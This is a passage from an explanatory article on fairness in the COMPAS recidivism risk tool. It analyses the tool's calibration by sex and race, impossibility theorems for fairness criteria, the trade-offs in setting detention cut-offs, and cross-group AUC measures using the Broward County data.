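At any given rate of reoffending on the graph, women's scores are one to two points higher than men's. A woman who scores 5, which is labeled higher risk, therefore has about the same recorded risk as a man who scores 3 or 4, which is labeled low risk.

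In a 2016 *Washington Post* article defending COMPAS's treatment of race, Sam Corbett-Davies and three colleagues argued that a score of seven should mean the same thing for Black and white defendants. They said that a tool that gave white defendants higher scores than equally risky Black defendants would violate equal treatment. Downey points out that COMPAS gives women higher scores than equally risky men. In Elements of Data Science's *Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2025 article based on the notebook, Downey concludes that COMPAS is unfair to women. Downey also objects in the notebook that if courts use the scores to decide whom to detain, they may hold lower-risk women while releasing higher-risk men.

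Broward County had evidence of this problem before it produced any of the scores in ProPublica's data. The Florida State University study from September 2010, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, followed 4,810 men and 765 women released from the county's jail before trial. The shares arrested again for any offence within a year were:

| | Low (1–4) | Medium (5–7) | High (8–10) |
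|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 11.2% | 19.6% | 51.3% |
| Men | 19.5% | 42.2% | 62.1% |

(The 51.3 percent here matches Downey's predictive value only by coincidence, since it covers different people, scores and follow-up.)

Women with a medium score were arrested again about as often as men with a low score. The rates were also close after six months (12.7 percent of these women and 11.7 percent of these men) and after nine months (16.5 and 16.1 percent).

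The estimates for high-scoring women are less stable. The gap between high-scoring women and high-scoring men shrank from 19 points at six months to 11 at twelve, but the researchers had a full year of follow-up for only 2,518 people, so the change could reflect who remained in the sample. They reported that men had higher arrest rates than women at every risk level, but still regarded the results as evidence that COMPAS was accurate because arrests rose with the risk level for both sexes.

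COMPAS is therefore not calibrated by gender, at least in Broward County. Higher scores do go with more reoffending among both women and men, and the score ranks people about equally well within each sex, with an AUC of 0.69 for women and 0.71 for men. But a score can have both properties and still overstate the risk of every woman relative to men, because neither property involves comparing women with men who have the same score.

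### "19.4 percent more likely"

In the ProPublica regression that produced the 45 percent figure for race, the coefficient for women is 0.221. The white man with no priors in the earlier example has a 17.9 percent chance of scoring 5 or more. A woman with the same record has a 21.3 percent chance, which is 19.4 percent higher in relative terms.

As with race, the percentage depends on the defendant chosen. With five priors, the woman's chance is 51 percent and the man's 45 percent, a relative difference of 12 percent. The coefficient is also fairly imprecise, with a 95 percent interval that corresponds to an increase of about 5 to 35 percent for the defendant with no priors.

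This result is compatible with the equal false positive rates because the regression compares women with men who have similar records, and women's records are lighter on average. Overall, 42 percent of women got the higher-risk label, compared with 47 percent of men.

Matloff (2022), in *Walk a Mile in Their Shoes*, separates the effect of lighter records from the remaining difference in scores. The method fits a model to one group, predicting decile scores from age, race, adult priors and juvenile offences. It then applies that model to the people in the other group and averages the predictions. For COMPAS, the results are:

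| | Scored like women | Scored like men |
|---|---|---|
| Women's mean decile | 4.05 (actual) | 3.60 |
| Men's mean decile | 5.04 | 4.50 (actual) |

Women had a mean score of 4.05, whereas men with the same characteristics would have averaged 3.60. Women's lighter records and other measured characteristics would by themselves have put their mean score 0.90 points below men's, but the actual gap is half that size.

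Matloff interprets the result as substantial bias against women. But the calculation does not use reoffending, so it cannot show whether the extra 0.45 points are an error. The model also leaves out questionnaire answers on work, education and drugs. These omitted answers are the most likely source of the difference if the COMPAS formula has no term for sex and Broward County scored everyone on the same scale, as it appears to have done. For example, women might have reported more trouble finding work than men with similar criminal records. Comparing women with a female norm group could also raise their deciles, if women in that group tended to have lower raw scores. Under either explanation, the calibration results suggest that the extra points are unwarranted, since women reoffended less often than men with the same score.

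### The violent recidivism score

In ProPublica's regression for violent recidivism scores, the coefficient for women is −0.729. A white man aged 25 to 45 with no priors, a felony charge and no later violent offence has a 9.6 percent chance of a medium or high score. A woman with the same record has a 4.9 percent chance, about half the man's.

The coefficient does not show that the violence score favours women. ProPublica's regression includes a person's number of priors but not how many were violent, while the COMPAS formula includes a separate scale for history of violence. If women's past offences were less often violent, women would rightly get lower scores than men with the same number of priors. The coefficient also does not measure calibration. Even if few women receive a high violence score, those who do may be less dangerous than men with the same score.

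Melissa Hamilton analysed the general recidivism scores of 6,172 people in the Broward data who were arrested in 2013 and 2014, and found that COMPAS overpredicted women's reoffending. In a separate analysis of the violence score, 25 percent of women rated high risk reoffended, compared with 52 percent of men. Research Outreach's *Justice served?* (2019), an article produced with Hamilton's approval, describes the study.

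Both rates are surprisingly high, since ProPublica found that only about 20 percent of all defendants with a medium or high violence score had a new violent charge. A stricter cut-off or a different sample could explain some of the discrepancy, so Hamilton's comparison between women and men is more informative than either percentage alone.

The earlier Florida State study found a much smaller difference. Among people with high violence scores, 8.3 percent of women and 9.9 percent of men were arrested for a new violent offence within a year. Very few women had high violence scores, and their results were erratic. Women with medium scores had higher rates of violent arrests than women with high scores, both after six months (4.4 versus 2.9 percent) and after nine months (11.5 versus 4.2 percent). The researchers warned that some groups contained too few women to support conclusions. The evidence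 that COMPAS overstates women's risk is therefore much stronger for general recidivism than for violence.

Hamilton suggests that COMPAS overpredicts recidivism for women because its developers trained it mostly on men and left out factors that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimisation, unstable relationships and parental stress. The first explanation fits the Broward results better. If missing risk factors were the main problem, COMPAS should be noticeably worse at telling higher-risk from lower-risk people among women than among men, but its AUC is only slightly lower for women. COMPAS ranks women reasonably well but places them too high on the scale it uses for both sexes. Adding questions about trauma might improve the ranking without lowering the scores.

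The problem also arises with other risk tools. In *Comparing meters to yards*, Zachary Hamilton studied a youth risk tool using data on 241,596 young people from ten states. Reoffending rates varied substantially by gender, and Hamilton concluded that tools built without regard to gender were likely to place some youths in too high a risk category.

### Which women are most affected

Averages for all women hide large differences by age and race. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, examined how recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data varies with these characteristics. One of their regressions has a separate term for every combination of sex, age band and race, so converting its coefficients into percentages recovers the recorded reoffending rate of each group:

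| Age | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 45% | 65% | 31% | 54% |
| 25 to 45 | 38% | 53% | 42% | 43% |
| Over 45 | 23% | 43% | 24% | 29% |

Among Black defendants, women reoffended much less often than men at every age. Among white defendants, the gap in reoffending rates between women and men was 23 points for those under 25 but only about one point for those aged 25 to 45. A tool that ignores sex could therefore overstate women's risk most among young women of both races and older Black women, and very little among white women aged 25 to 45.

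Xiong and Gao also estimated how much of the variation in reoffending each characteristic explains. They simulated the causal links from sex, race and age to criminal history and reoffending, then redrew one characteristic at random and measured how much the simulated outcomes changed. Sex accounted for about 10 percent of the variation among defendants under 25, 2 percent among those aged 25 to 45 and 3 percent among those over 45. These shares depend on the assumed causal links. The p-values in the regression deserve little weight, because the researchers tried all 24 possible reference groups and chose the one with the most significant coefficients. Neither the assumed links nor the choice of reference group affects the rates in the table.

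To find out where the scores themselves go wrong, Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, developed a method that searches for the most affected subgroup instead of relying on an analyst to guess it. They applied it to the sample of 6,172 defendants. To audit the scores for women, the method first uses data on men to estimate the result each woman would have had if sex made no difference, given her race, age, charge and priors. It then searches combinations of these characteristics for the group of women whose actual results depart furthest from the estimates. The answer depends on the fairness measure:

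| Measure | Group found | Women | Men in the same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Six or more priors | 80% of 40 | 65% of 309 |
| Reoffending rate, given the score | Under 25 | 38% of 246 | 60% of 1,101 |
| Positive predictive value | No priors | 33% of 150 | 50% of 403 |

Women and men have equal false positive rates overall, but the first row shows that the rates differ among people with long records. Of the women with six or more priors who did not reoffend, 80 percent had the higher-risk label, compared with 65 percent of such men. These women hardly affect the overall rate for women because they make up only about 5 percent of the women who did not reoffend. The corresponding share for men is 12 percent. The overall rates match partly because women have fewer priors, which offsets their higher scores compared with men who have similar records.

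The 80 percent figure is based on only 40 women, so its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 65 to 90 percent. The other two gaps are based on larger groups. The interval is about 32 to 44 percent for young women's reoffending rate and about 26 to 41 percent for the predictive value among women with no priors, both well below the men's figures. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the method picks out the group with the most extreme result, which tends to exaggerate the gap.

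The third row shows that two thirds of the women who had no priors but got the higher-risk label did not reoffend. This may be the most important row in practice, because a judge might reasonably expect a high score for someone with no record to reflect some other serious warning sign.

In the same audit, the racial gap in false positive rates is mainly among men. Of the men who did not reoffend, 44 percent of Black men were labeled higher risk, compared with 19 percent of other men. Working back from the published counts gives rates of about 35 percent for Black women and 24 percent for other women. Rounding makes each estimate uncertain by about four points, but the gap among women appears to be roughly half as large as among men.

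Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, looked only at the 3,317 people with the higher-risk label and compared each group's positive predictive value with the overall 61 percent. Rather than report only the observed gap, they calculated a bound, the smallest gap that the data support at a chosen level of confidence. At the 90 percent level, the results for two groups of white women stand out:

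- **White women under 25** had a predictive value at least 15.4 points below the overall figure, so no higher than about 46 percent. Boxer and colleagues' slightly smaller sample contains 57 such women, of whom 39 percent reoffended.
- **White women over 45** had a predictive value at least 12.1 points below the overall figure, or no higher than about 49 percent. This group had only 27 members.

The label was more reliable for young men. Its predictive value was at least 6.6 points higher for men under 25 of all races than for white defendants as a whole, and at least 8 points higher for young Black men.

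Most groups of women had predictive values below the overall figure. The most sensitive of the three new tests, which the researchers designed as an early warning, did not detect a shortfall for white women aged 25 to 45 or for Black women over 45. The result for white women fits the reoffending rates above, since white women and men in that age band reoffended almost equally often. The result for Black women is less expected, because those over 45 reoffended far less often than Black men of the same age. But few women over 45 got the higher-risk label, so the test may have missed a real gap. The audit also left out six combinations of race and age with fewer than eight women each, including Hispanic women under 25.

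Tang and colleagues compared these women with all labelled defendants rather than with men of the same age and race, so their results combine the effects of sex, age and race. Much of the shortfall for white women over 45 may reflect their age, because white men over 45 also reoffended at a low rate, only five points higher than the women's. For white women under 25, sex is a more plausible explanation, because young white men reoffended at a much higher rate than young white women. The researchers also calculated each bound without adjusting for the number of groups they examined, so some of the smaller shortfalls may be due to chance.

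## Why equal error rates and equal predictive values cannot both hold

COMPAS has similar predictive values for Black and white defendants and similar error rates for women and men. It does not have both in either comparison, and could not with these base rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation that relates a group's error rates to its predictive value and base rate.

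### Chouldechova's identity

The derivation needs only the four cells of a group's table. True positives are the people with the higher-risk label who reoffended. The false positive rate equals a product of three fractions:

false positives / non-reoffenders = (reoffenders / non-reoffenders) × (false positives / true positives) × (true positives / reoffenders)

The numbers of reoffenders and true positives cancel, so the two sides are equal. Each fraction on the right can be written in terms of a familiar measure:

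- Reoffenders / non-reoffenders is the group's odds of reoffending, p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate.
- False positives / true positives is the number of wrong higher-risk labels for each right one, (1 − PPV) / PPV.
- True positives / reoffenders is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR.

Substituting these gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity holds for any tool and any group with at least one true positive and one non-reoffender. For the Broward defendants, the last column below is the product of the other three:

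| | Odds of reoffending | Wrong labels per right label | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.555 | 0.950 | 0.608 | 0.321 |
| Men | 0.898 | 0.574 | 0.629 | 0.324 |
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

If two groups have different odds of reoffending, they must also differ in at least one other column. The odds are 1.62 times as high for men as for women and 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so the imbalance is almost the same in both comparisons. Between men and women, nearly all of it appears in the predictive values. Men have 0.60 times as many wrong labels per right label, while the error rates barely differ. Between Black and white defendants, the corresponding ratio is 0.85, which accounts for little of the imbalance. The rest appears in the error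 rates, with a true positive rate 1.38 times as high for Black defendants and a false positive rate 1.91 times as high.

The identity can also be used to calculate how removing one gap would affect the other. If Black defendants had the same error rates as white defendants and their base rate stayed at 51 percent, their positive predictive value would be 70 percent, against 59 percent for white defendants. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova tried something similar with the real scores. Reinterpreting them so that they were wrong equally often about both groups raised the predictive value for Black defendants from 63 to 69 percent and left it at 59 percent for white defendants. For women, raising the predictive value to the men's level without changing the true positive rate would cut the false positive rate to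 19 percent, compared with 32 percent for men. Downey's *Elements of Data Science* raises the possibility of a compromise, a "tempered" test in which both kinds of measure vary somewhat with the base rate.

Two groups with different base rates can have equal predictive values and equal false positive rates if their false negative rates differ, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. In Broward, the tool would have to flag 1.63 times as large a share of white reoffenders as of Black reoffenders. Some difference between the groups is therefore inevitable, but the identity alone does not explain why Black defendants have the higher false positive rate. ProPublica's article makes a stronger claim, describing the racial bias it found as an inevitable result of the test's design.

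The conflict has one exception besides equal base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that it disappears if a tool makes no false positives. Both sides of the identity are then zero, whatever the base rate. Such a tool could still miss some reoffenders, but it could label as high risk only people who were certain to reoffend, which no available risk tool can do.

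Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who adjust their behaviour to the classification rule, and proves that a rule can then achieve both predictive parity and error rate balance. This is consistent with the identity, because the rule affects how many people in each group offend. The result does not make it possible to satisfy both criteria in the existing Broward records, where the base rates are fixed.

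### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to labels at a single cut-off. It does not cover calibration, which can hold even when predictive values at a cut-off differ. The first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) wrongly treated equal predictive values as a consequence of calibration. The 2017 version corrected this.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They consider scores that are meant as probabilities and set three conditions:

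- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent reoffend.
- **Balance for the negative class.** Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

The balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores with many values. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

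The proof is short. Let x be the average score of a group's non-reoffenders and y the average score of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate p, since at every score the share who reoffend equals the score. The group's average is also a weighted average of x and y, so

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With the Broward base rates, x = 0.555 × (1 − y) for women and x = 0.898 × (1 − y) for men. Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which means perfect prediction, with every reoffender scoring 1 and every non-reoffender scoring 0. Any other solution requires the two multipliers to be equal, and therefore equal base rates.

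When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it does not necessarily do so. Giving everyone the base rate as their score always meets them, but does not distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are close to equal or prediction is close to perfect. These results apply to human judgements of risk as well as to software.

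COMPAS deciles are not probabilities, but an analyst can replace each decile with the share of people at that score who reoffended. These shares are similar across racial groups, so calibration by race roughly holds, and the theorem implies that at least one balance condition fails. The shares differ between men and women, so calibration by sex fails. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) lists several later impossibility results, including a proof by Stewart and colleagues that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration.

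These results leave one way to combine calibration with equal error rates, because the theorem applies both requirements to the same output. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) instead requires calibration of the score and equal error rates only for the label produced by one cut-off.

In the Broward data, for example, 51 percent of women and 64 percent of men with the higher-risk label reoffended, as did 24 percent of women and 33 percent of men with the low-risk label. Suppose each person gets a new score equal to the reoffending rate for people of their sex with the same label. The new scores are calibrated, and a cut-off of 50 percent reproduces the old labels, whose error rates are nearly equal for women and men.

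The drawbacks in the example are that the predictive values still differ, as the identity requires, and that the new score no longer distinguishes among women, or among men, who have the same label. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar designed an algorithm that searches for the most accurate score meeting both requirements. Applied to COMPAS, it removed the racial gap in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. The method works only if the data predict the outcome well enough in both groups, and its labels generally differ from those the best available risk estimates would give.

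### One standard, unequal error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and their co-authors argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of unfairness, because they can arise even when a decision-maker knows everyone's true risk and holds everyone to the same standard. An invented example shows how. Each group below has 100 people, and a judge who knows their exact risks detains everyone whose risk is at least 50 percent:

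| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% risk | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| People with a 40% risk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| People with a 60% risk | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% | 100% |

In group A, the judge detains 50 people, of whom 20 would not have reoffended. The group has 60 such people, so the false positive rate is 20 / 60, or 33 percent. In group B, the rate is 8 / 72, or 11 percent. The judge has treated equally risky people alike, but group A has more people above the threshold. Groups A and C have the same base rate but very different error rates, because everyone in group C is just below the threshold.

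Economists call this problem infra-marginality. A test for discrimination should focus on the margin, the level of risk at which the decision changes from release to detention. But error rates are averages over everyone above or below the margin, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

This explains the direction of the racial gap in Broward, which the identity does not determine. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) built a model of the risk of a violent offence within two years, using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants. The model did not use race, and its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for the COMPAS violence score. A single threshold set to detain the riskiest 30 percent of defendants would have detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those with no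 new violent offence, the figures would have been 32 percent and 14 percent. A larger share of Black defendants had high estimated risks, partly because they had more prior arrests.

False positive rates can also fall for reasons that help no one. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made their risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people. The racial gap in false positive rates closed once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. In another example, police begin arresting many Black people for minor drug offences, and courts release them because they are unlikely to be violent. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the denominator now includes more harmless defendants, but the policy has arguably harmed Black people.

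This argument does not show that COMPAS is fair. Calibration is a weak safeguard against discrimination, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues show with a hypothetical official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants both reoffend at a rate of 20 percent, and the official detains anyone with an estimated risk of 30 percent or more. The official uses prior arrests to give Black defendants risk scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the same threshold applies to everyone, but the official detains only Black defendants.

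The argument does not support COMPAS in the comparison by sex either. Women score higher than equally risky men, so a shared cut-off flags women at a lower actual risk than men. The nearly equal error rates do not reveal this difference.

### The cost of equal false positive rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, if officials want equal false positive rates while preventing as much violent crime as possible, the best rule generally sets a different risk threshold for each race. They then estimated what such rules would cost in Broward County. Each rule detained 30 percent of defendants, and they compared it with a single threshold that detained the same number:

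| Requirement | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees below the single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

With equal false positive rates, about one in seven detainees would be someone the single threshold would release, and an equal number of riskier people would be released instead.

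Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a detention threshold of 25 percent risk. Equalizing false positive rates would then require thresholds of 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (They assign these figures the other way round, apparently by mistake, since they go on to say that white defendants would face the overly strict threshold.) This rule would jail a white defendant with a 20 percent risk but release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk. American courts would probably apply their most demanding test to it, because it classifies people by race. The higher threshold for Black defendants could also harm Black communities, if the victims of the people released mostly live there.

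These losses are measured against an ideal rule, not Broward judges' actual decisions, so a rule with equal false positive rates could still be safer than existing practice. The estimates also assume that every violent crime does the same harm and every detention imposes the same burden, and they leave out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say it is unclear which policy is best in any given case.

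Defenders of error rate balance care about who is harmed by mistakes. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop a method for equalizing error rates, told ProPublica that without such a requirement one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Chouldechova shows that if the higher-risk label adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for Black non-reoffenders exceeds that for white non-reoffenders by the fixed penalty times the gap in false positive rates. With the Broward rates, a label that added 100 days in jail would mean an average of 21 more days for Black non-reoffenders than for white non-reoffenders. Chouldechova found a gap even among defendants charged with misdemeanours who had few priors.

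*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the right fairness measure depends on the decision. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs a calibrated score. In a detention decision, however, a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, so due process calls for equal false positive rates.

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, similarly argues that predictive parity concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how the official should act. The article proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as proof. In Broward there were 1.5 false positives for every false negative among Black defendants and 0.8 among white defendants. By this measure, women also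 fare worse than men (1.5 against 1.0), although the two sexes have almost the same error rates. The difference between the sexes nearly disappears if one divides the error rates instead of the counts, so the result depends on how one reads the proposal.

Infra-marginality is a strong objection to treating unequal error rates as proof that a tool misestimates Black defendants' risk. It is weaker against Srebro's point, since harmless Black defendants are still more likely to go to jail even if every risk estimate is right. But separate thresholds may be a poor remedy. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off. To reduce the harm under a single threshold, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold for everyone, or replacing jail with community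 supervision so that mistakes do less damage.

### What a cut-off trades

Raising the threshold for detention means detaining fewer people who would not reoffend but releasing more who would. Corbett-Davies and Goel show how an official could choose a threshold. If c is the harm of detaining a person and b is the benefit of preventing a crime, detention is worthwhile when the person's risk is at least c / b. An official who thinks the benefit is twice the harm should therefore set the threshold at 50 percent. Conversely, any choice of threshold implies a view about how large the harm is relative to the benefit.

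Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024), in *Code is law*, measured this trade in the Broward data. Their test sample had 1,440 defendants, of whom 514 reoffended and 926 did not. They counted the mistakes a judge would make by jailing everyone at or above a given score:

| Cut-off | Jailed but would not have reoffended | Released and reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 577 | 73 |
| 7 | 239 | 275 |

Raising the cut-off from 4 to 7 spares 338 harmless people from jail and releases 202 more reoffenders, or about 1.7 people spared for each additional reoffender released. The lower cut-off is therefore better if releasing a reoffender is more than 1.7 times as bad as jailing a harmless person. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio ranging from 2.6 to more than 15. By any of those estimates, a cut-off of 4 is better than 7, even though it produces eight times as many false positives as false negatives.

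Engel and colleagues nevertheless call COMPAS biased against defendants, because a judge who wanted the fewest mistakes overall would set the cut-off at 9. But minimizing total mistakes treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they acknowledge is also a value judgement. Their complaint about who makes that judgement is more persuasive. Northpointe's manual leaves users to decide what level of risk is a problem, but judges see the labels low, medium and high without learning how many harmless people each cut-off would put in jail. Engel and colleagues want legislatures or courts to choose the balance openly.

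The scores in this table differ from the deciles that Broward judges saw, because Engel and colleagues did not know which norm group the county had used and sorted the raw scores into ten new groups of roughly equal size. Their cut-off of 4 includes raw scores just above −1.2, which would fall in the second decile of Northpointe's composite norm group. Their cut-off of 7 starts at about −0.5, in the fourth decile of that group, which is closer to ProPublica's cut-off of 5. The table also overstates how many offences pretrial detention can prevent, because it counts offences over two years, including some that people would have committed after their trials.

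Engel and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict when the COMPAS label would be wrong, and used these predictions to correct the label. At almost any cut-off, following the corrected labels would have meant releasing about 82 percent of the people who did not reoffend but jailing only 39 percent of those who did. The correction reduced the racial disparity but did not eliminate it.

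## Ranking pairs of people within a group and across groups

Error rates and predictive values depend on where an agency sets the cut-off. In its 2016 reply to ProPublica, Northpointe also used a measure that needs no cut-off, the AUC, which compares reoffenders with non-reoffenders pair by pair. Calculated separately for each race, the AUC was 0.692 for Black defendants and 0.693 for white defendants. If the true values were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large 92 percent of the time (p = 0.92). Northpointe called this result "accuracy equity" and counted it in favour of COMPAS.

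The AUCs for men and women are also close, at 0.708 and 0.693 in Downey's notebook from Elements of Data Science. The file has only 498 female reoffenders, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.017, slightly more than the difference. The two ROC curves nearly coincide, and Downey infers that COMPAS could be calibrated equally well for both sexes. Each decile would then be read as a lower risk for a woman than for a man, which would not change the order of the scores within either sex.

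Within-group AUC therefore favours COMPAS in both comparisons. Error rates favour it only for sex, and predictive values only for race.

### The quarrel over concordance and ROC curves

Northpointe accused ProPublica of misdefining concordance, the version of AUC used in survival analysis, as "percent accuracy". A concordance of 66 percent means that the score ranks 66 percent of pairs correctly, not that 66 percent of defendants got the right label. ProPublica replied that its methodology never used the phrase. It had called concordance an indicator of predictive accuracy, as Northpointe had in a 2008 validation study. This dispute over wording did not change any of the results.

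ProPublica said Northpointe's smooth ROC curves concealed differences between Black and white defendants. Decile scores take only ten values, so an accurate ROC curve consists of straight segments between a few points. ProPublica published unsmoothed curves on which the differences were visible. But two curves with different shapes can have the same area under them, and an analyst can calculate the AUC by counting pairs, without drawing a curve. ProPublica's objection therefore applies more to Northpointe's graph than to its AUC figures.

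Northpointe also pointed out that the AUC was highest in the sample with complete case records. ProPublica accepted that accuracy was lower in its survival sample, but said it had used the most complete data each method allowed.

The AUCs can be equal even when the error rates are so different because Black and white defendants have similar ROC curves, but the same cut-off falls at different points on them. At a cut-off of 5, white defendants have a false positive rate of 24 percent and a true positive rate of 52 percent. Black defendants have rates of 45 and 72 percent at that cut-off, and 14 and 38 percent at a cut-off of 8, according to Flores and colleagues. The point for white defendants lies close to a line between the two points for Black defendants, so Black defendants would have roughly the error rates of white defendants if their cut-off were about 7 instead of 5. AUC covers the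 whole curve, so it does not reflect where a cut-off falls on it.

### Pairs that within-group AUC leaves out

A small invented example shows the problem more directly. It has four people, a reoffender and a non-reoffender of each sex. In both pairs the reoffender scores 6 and the non-reoffender 3. Now add 4 to both women's scores:

| | Reoffender | Non-reoffender |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 6 | 3 |
| Women, original scores | 6 | 3 |
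| Women, after adding 4 | 10 | 7 |

Within each sex, the reoffender has the higher score both before and after the change, so the AUC is 1 for men and for women. But the woman who did not reoffend now scores 7 and the man who reoffended scores 6, so an official working down a single list ranked by score would reach her before him.

Within-group AUC compares only people in the same group, so it does not show how often the positive cases in one group rank above the negative cases in another. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), a study of medical risk models, warns that comparing AUCs between groups can mislead for this reason.

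Comparing people only within their own group omits many pairs. The Black and white defendants in ProPublica's file form about 9.4 million pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, and 48 percent of those pairs consist of two people of different races. In the full file, 31 percent of such pairs consist of two people of different sexes.

### Cross-group AUC

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for these pairs. They argue that officials often use risk scores to decide how much of something a person gets, such as supervision or social services, not only to make yes-or-no decisions. For these uses, the order of the scores matters along the whole scale.

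Their measure is the cross-group AUC, or xAUC. For two groups a and b,

xAUC(a, b) = the probability that a random reoffender from a has a higher score than a random non-reoffender from b

To estimate it, an analyst pairs every reoffender in a with every non-reoffender in b and finds the share of pairs in which the reoffender scores higher:

xAUC(a, b) = (pairs in which the reoffender scores higher) / (reoffenders in a × non-reoffenders in b)

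Kallus and Zhou's formula counts ties as zero, which makes little difference for a model that outputs fine-grained probabilities. COMPAS deciles and labels produce many ties, so it is better to count each tie as half a correct ranking, as ordinary AUC does.

xAUC(a, b) is also the area under the cross-ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate of group a against the false positive rate of group b at every cut-off.

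Swapping the groups gives a second value, xAUC(b, a), and the difference between the two values is the xAUC gap. In the example with four people, the female reoffender ranks above the male non-reoffender, so xAUC(women, men) is 1. The male reoffender ranks below the female non-reoffender, so xAUC(men, women) is 0 and the gap is 1, the largest possible.

A positive gap means that group a's scores are high relative to group b's. Whether this harms group a depends on how the score is used. If high scores lead to detention, the harm falls on non-reoffenders in a who rank above reoffenders in b. If high scores bring extra help, group a benefits. A perfect score has cross-group AUCs of 1 and a random score 0.5, so neither has a gap.

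Kallus and Zhou also give a formula for scores that follow a normal distribution among the reoffenders and the non-reoffenders of each group:

xAUC(a, b) = Φ[(mean score of a's reoffenders − mean score of b's non-reoffenders) / √(sum of the two variances)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The formula shows how large a gap can exist alongside equal AUCs. Suppose that every distribution has a standard deviation of 1, and that reoffenders in each group score on average 0.7 points higher than non-reoffenders. Both within-group AUCs are then 0.69, close to the COMPAS figures. Raising everyone's score in group a changes only the cross-group values:

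| Points added in group a | AUC within each group | xAUC(a, b) | xAUC(b, a) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

### How the parts add up to the overall AUC

With two groups, every pair of a reoffender and a non-reoffender is one of four kinds. Kallus and Zhou show that the overall AUC is a weighted average over the four:

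AUC = w₁ × AUC(a) + w₂ × AUC(b) + w₃ × xAUC(a, b) + w₄ × xAUC(b, a)

Each weight is the share of all pairs that are of that kind.

Downey's results, which use all ten deciles, give an AUC of 0.706 for the whole file, 0.708 for men and 0.693 for women. Pairs of two men make up 66 percent of the total and pairs of two women 3 percent. The remaining 31 percent pair a man with a woman, and their average AUC must be about 0.70 to produce the overall figure. COMPAS therefore ranks a man and a woman about as well, on average, as two people of the same sex. This average does not show whether COMPAS ranks pairs of a male reoffender and a female non-reoffender as well as pairs of a female reoffender and a male non-reoffender.

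A ranking with a gap of zero can still be poor. *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine people whose original order has a gap of 0.75. Two other ways of merging the two groups, which keep the order within each group, both reduce the gap to zero, but one has an overall AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

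### Kallus and Zhou's result for the Broward data

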